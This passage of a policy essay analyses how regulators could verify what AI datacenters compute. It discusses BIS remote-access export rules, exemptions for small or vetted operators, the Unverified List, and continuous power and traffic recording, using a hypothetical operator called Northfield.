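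But the presumption does not catch an operator that lies. An untrusted datacenter would supply a false customer list rather than withhold the real one, and the supplier would then have evidence that it lacked knowledge. Under BIS's explanation, a supplier also needs a licence if it knows that an apparently acceptable customer is training models for a Chinese company. A customer list would not show what the customer was training, so someone would need to measure what the chips do.

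The rule will also produce false alarms. A datacenter may be unable to provide the information because its contracts don't require customers to supply it, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that many existing contracts may have this gap. Those datacenters will lose access to chips, or wait for a licence, without having served anyone they shouldn't. The firm adds that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must add up the chips used by unrelated restricted customers. An operator could therefore break the rule by mistake.

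Its legal basis is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now asserts that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. Earlier in 2026, BIS had issued guidance telling bona fide datacenter operators that they could carry on until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Within months, BIS went from a presumption in operators' favour to one against them, which is a reason to write such presumptions into statutes rather than leave them to an agency.

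### Mixed schemes

A regulator can presume compliance by some operators and monitor others. Export controls offer three ways to divide operators, though each was designed to control where chips go rather than what they compute.

| Who gets the benefit of the doubt | Example | How a cheat could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyers | The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for low volumes | Divide purchases among several companies |
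| Operators with a good record | Advance approval for vetted datacenters | Behave well until approved |
| Everyone, until they refuse a check or arouse suspicion | BIS's Unverified List | Supply convincing false records |

Exempting small sites makes sense because they can do less harm, while part of the cost of monitoring is the same at any size. Suppose the potential harm is $500,000 per chip, which gives the $10 billion assumed for Northfield, and monitoring costs at least $10 million a year. If p is 1% and the other values stay the same, monitoring is worth its cost at sites with more than about 2,500 chips. That threshold would soon be too high. If developers needed a third as many chips for the same model a year later, it would have to fall to about 840.

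The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally withdrawn, would have let each recipient import up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, so three shell companies could have bought the 5,000 chips in Northfield's warehouse in a single year. A size exemption therefore has to be based on the total number of chips under common ownership or control, and the regulator has to be able to identify the owners.

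Operators with a record of compliance are a more promising group to exempt. In 2024 BIS began to offer foreign datacenters advance approval, so that suppliers could ship to them without a licence for each sale. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country had to give assurances that the technology would be safe. BIS abolished that programme for datacenters in the November 2026 rule but kept preapproval in some cases. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes an exception for preapproved entities in the United Arab Emirates. BIS also treats American buyers in the five countries more lightly, using nationality as a substitute for a compliance record. This is convenient for BIS, but nationality is weak evidence of how a particular company behaves.

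A clean record is good evidence of compliance only if violations would probably have been detected. Suppose one operator in 20 cheats every year, and a company has just finished a year with no detected violations. If a monitor would have caught 95% of violations, the chance that the company is a cheat falls from 5% to about 0.3%, which is below the break-even point of 0.55%. If the regulator relied on company reports and would have caught only 5%, the chance falls to just 4.8%. Operators should therefore earn the presumption of compliance while monitored, and a long history of clean self-reports should count for very little. A company could still behave well during its trial period and cheat afterwards, so the regulator would have to keep some random checks.

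The third approach presumes compliance until something goes wrong. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if BIS cannot complete a check on exported goods, for example because the company can't show what happened to them or because its government won't cooperate. BIS doesn't have to prove an offence to list a company, and it removes the company once it has verified that the company is genuine. This suits a situation in which most alarms are false.

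If a regulator waits for suspicion before it starts monitoring, the evidence may already be gone. If Northfield's regulator installed its first monitor after a tip-off, it could not reconstruct training runs that had already finished. It can avoid this by separating recording from inspection. Every large site would continuously record power readings and hashes of its traffic, at a small part of the cost of a full monitoring system. The regulator would inspect a small random sample at proven operators and a larger one at new operators, and would investigate further only after an unexplained mismatch, a tip-off or a refusal.

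Northfield and the regulator could then share the burden of proof. Northfield would have to show that its records were complete, because only Northfield could have kept them, and the regulator would have to show that they revealed a breach. This seems fairer than a full presumption either way, and an honest operator could meet its duty. The hidden warehouse would have no such records, so the regulator would have to start from chip sales, and Northfield would have to account for any chips that were not reporting.
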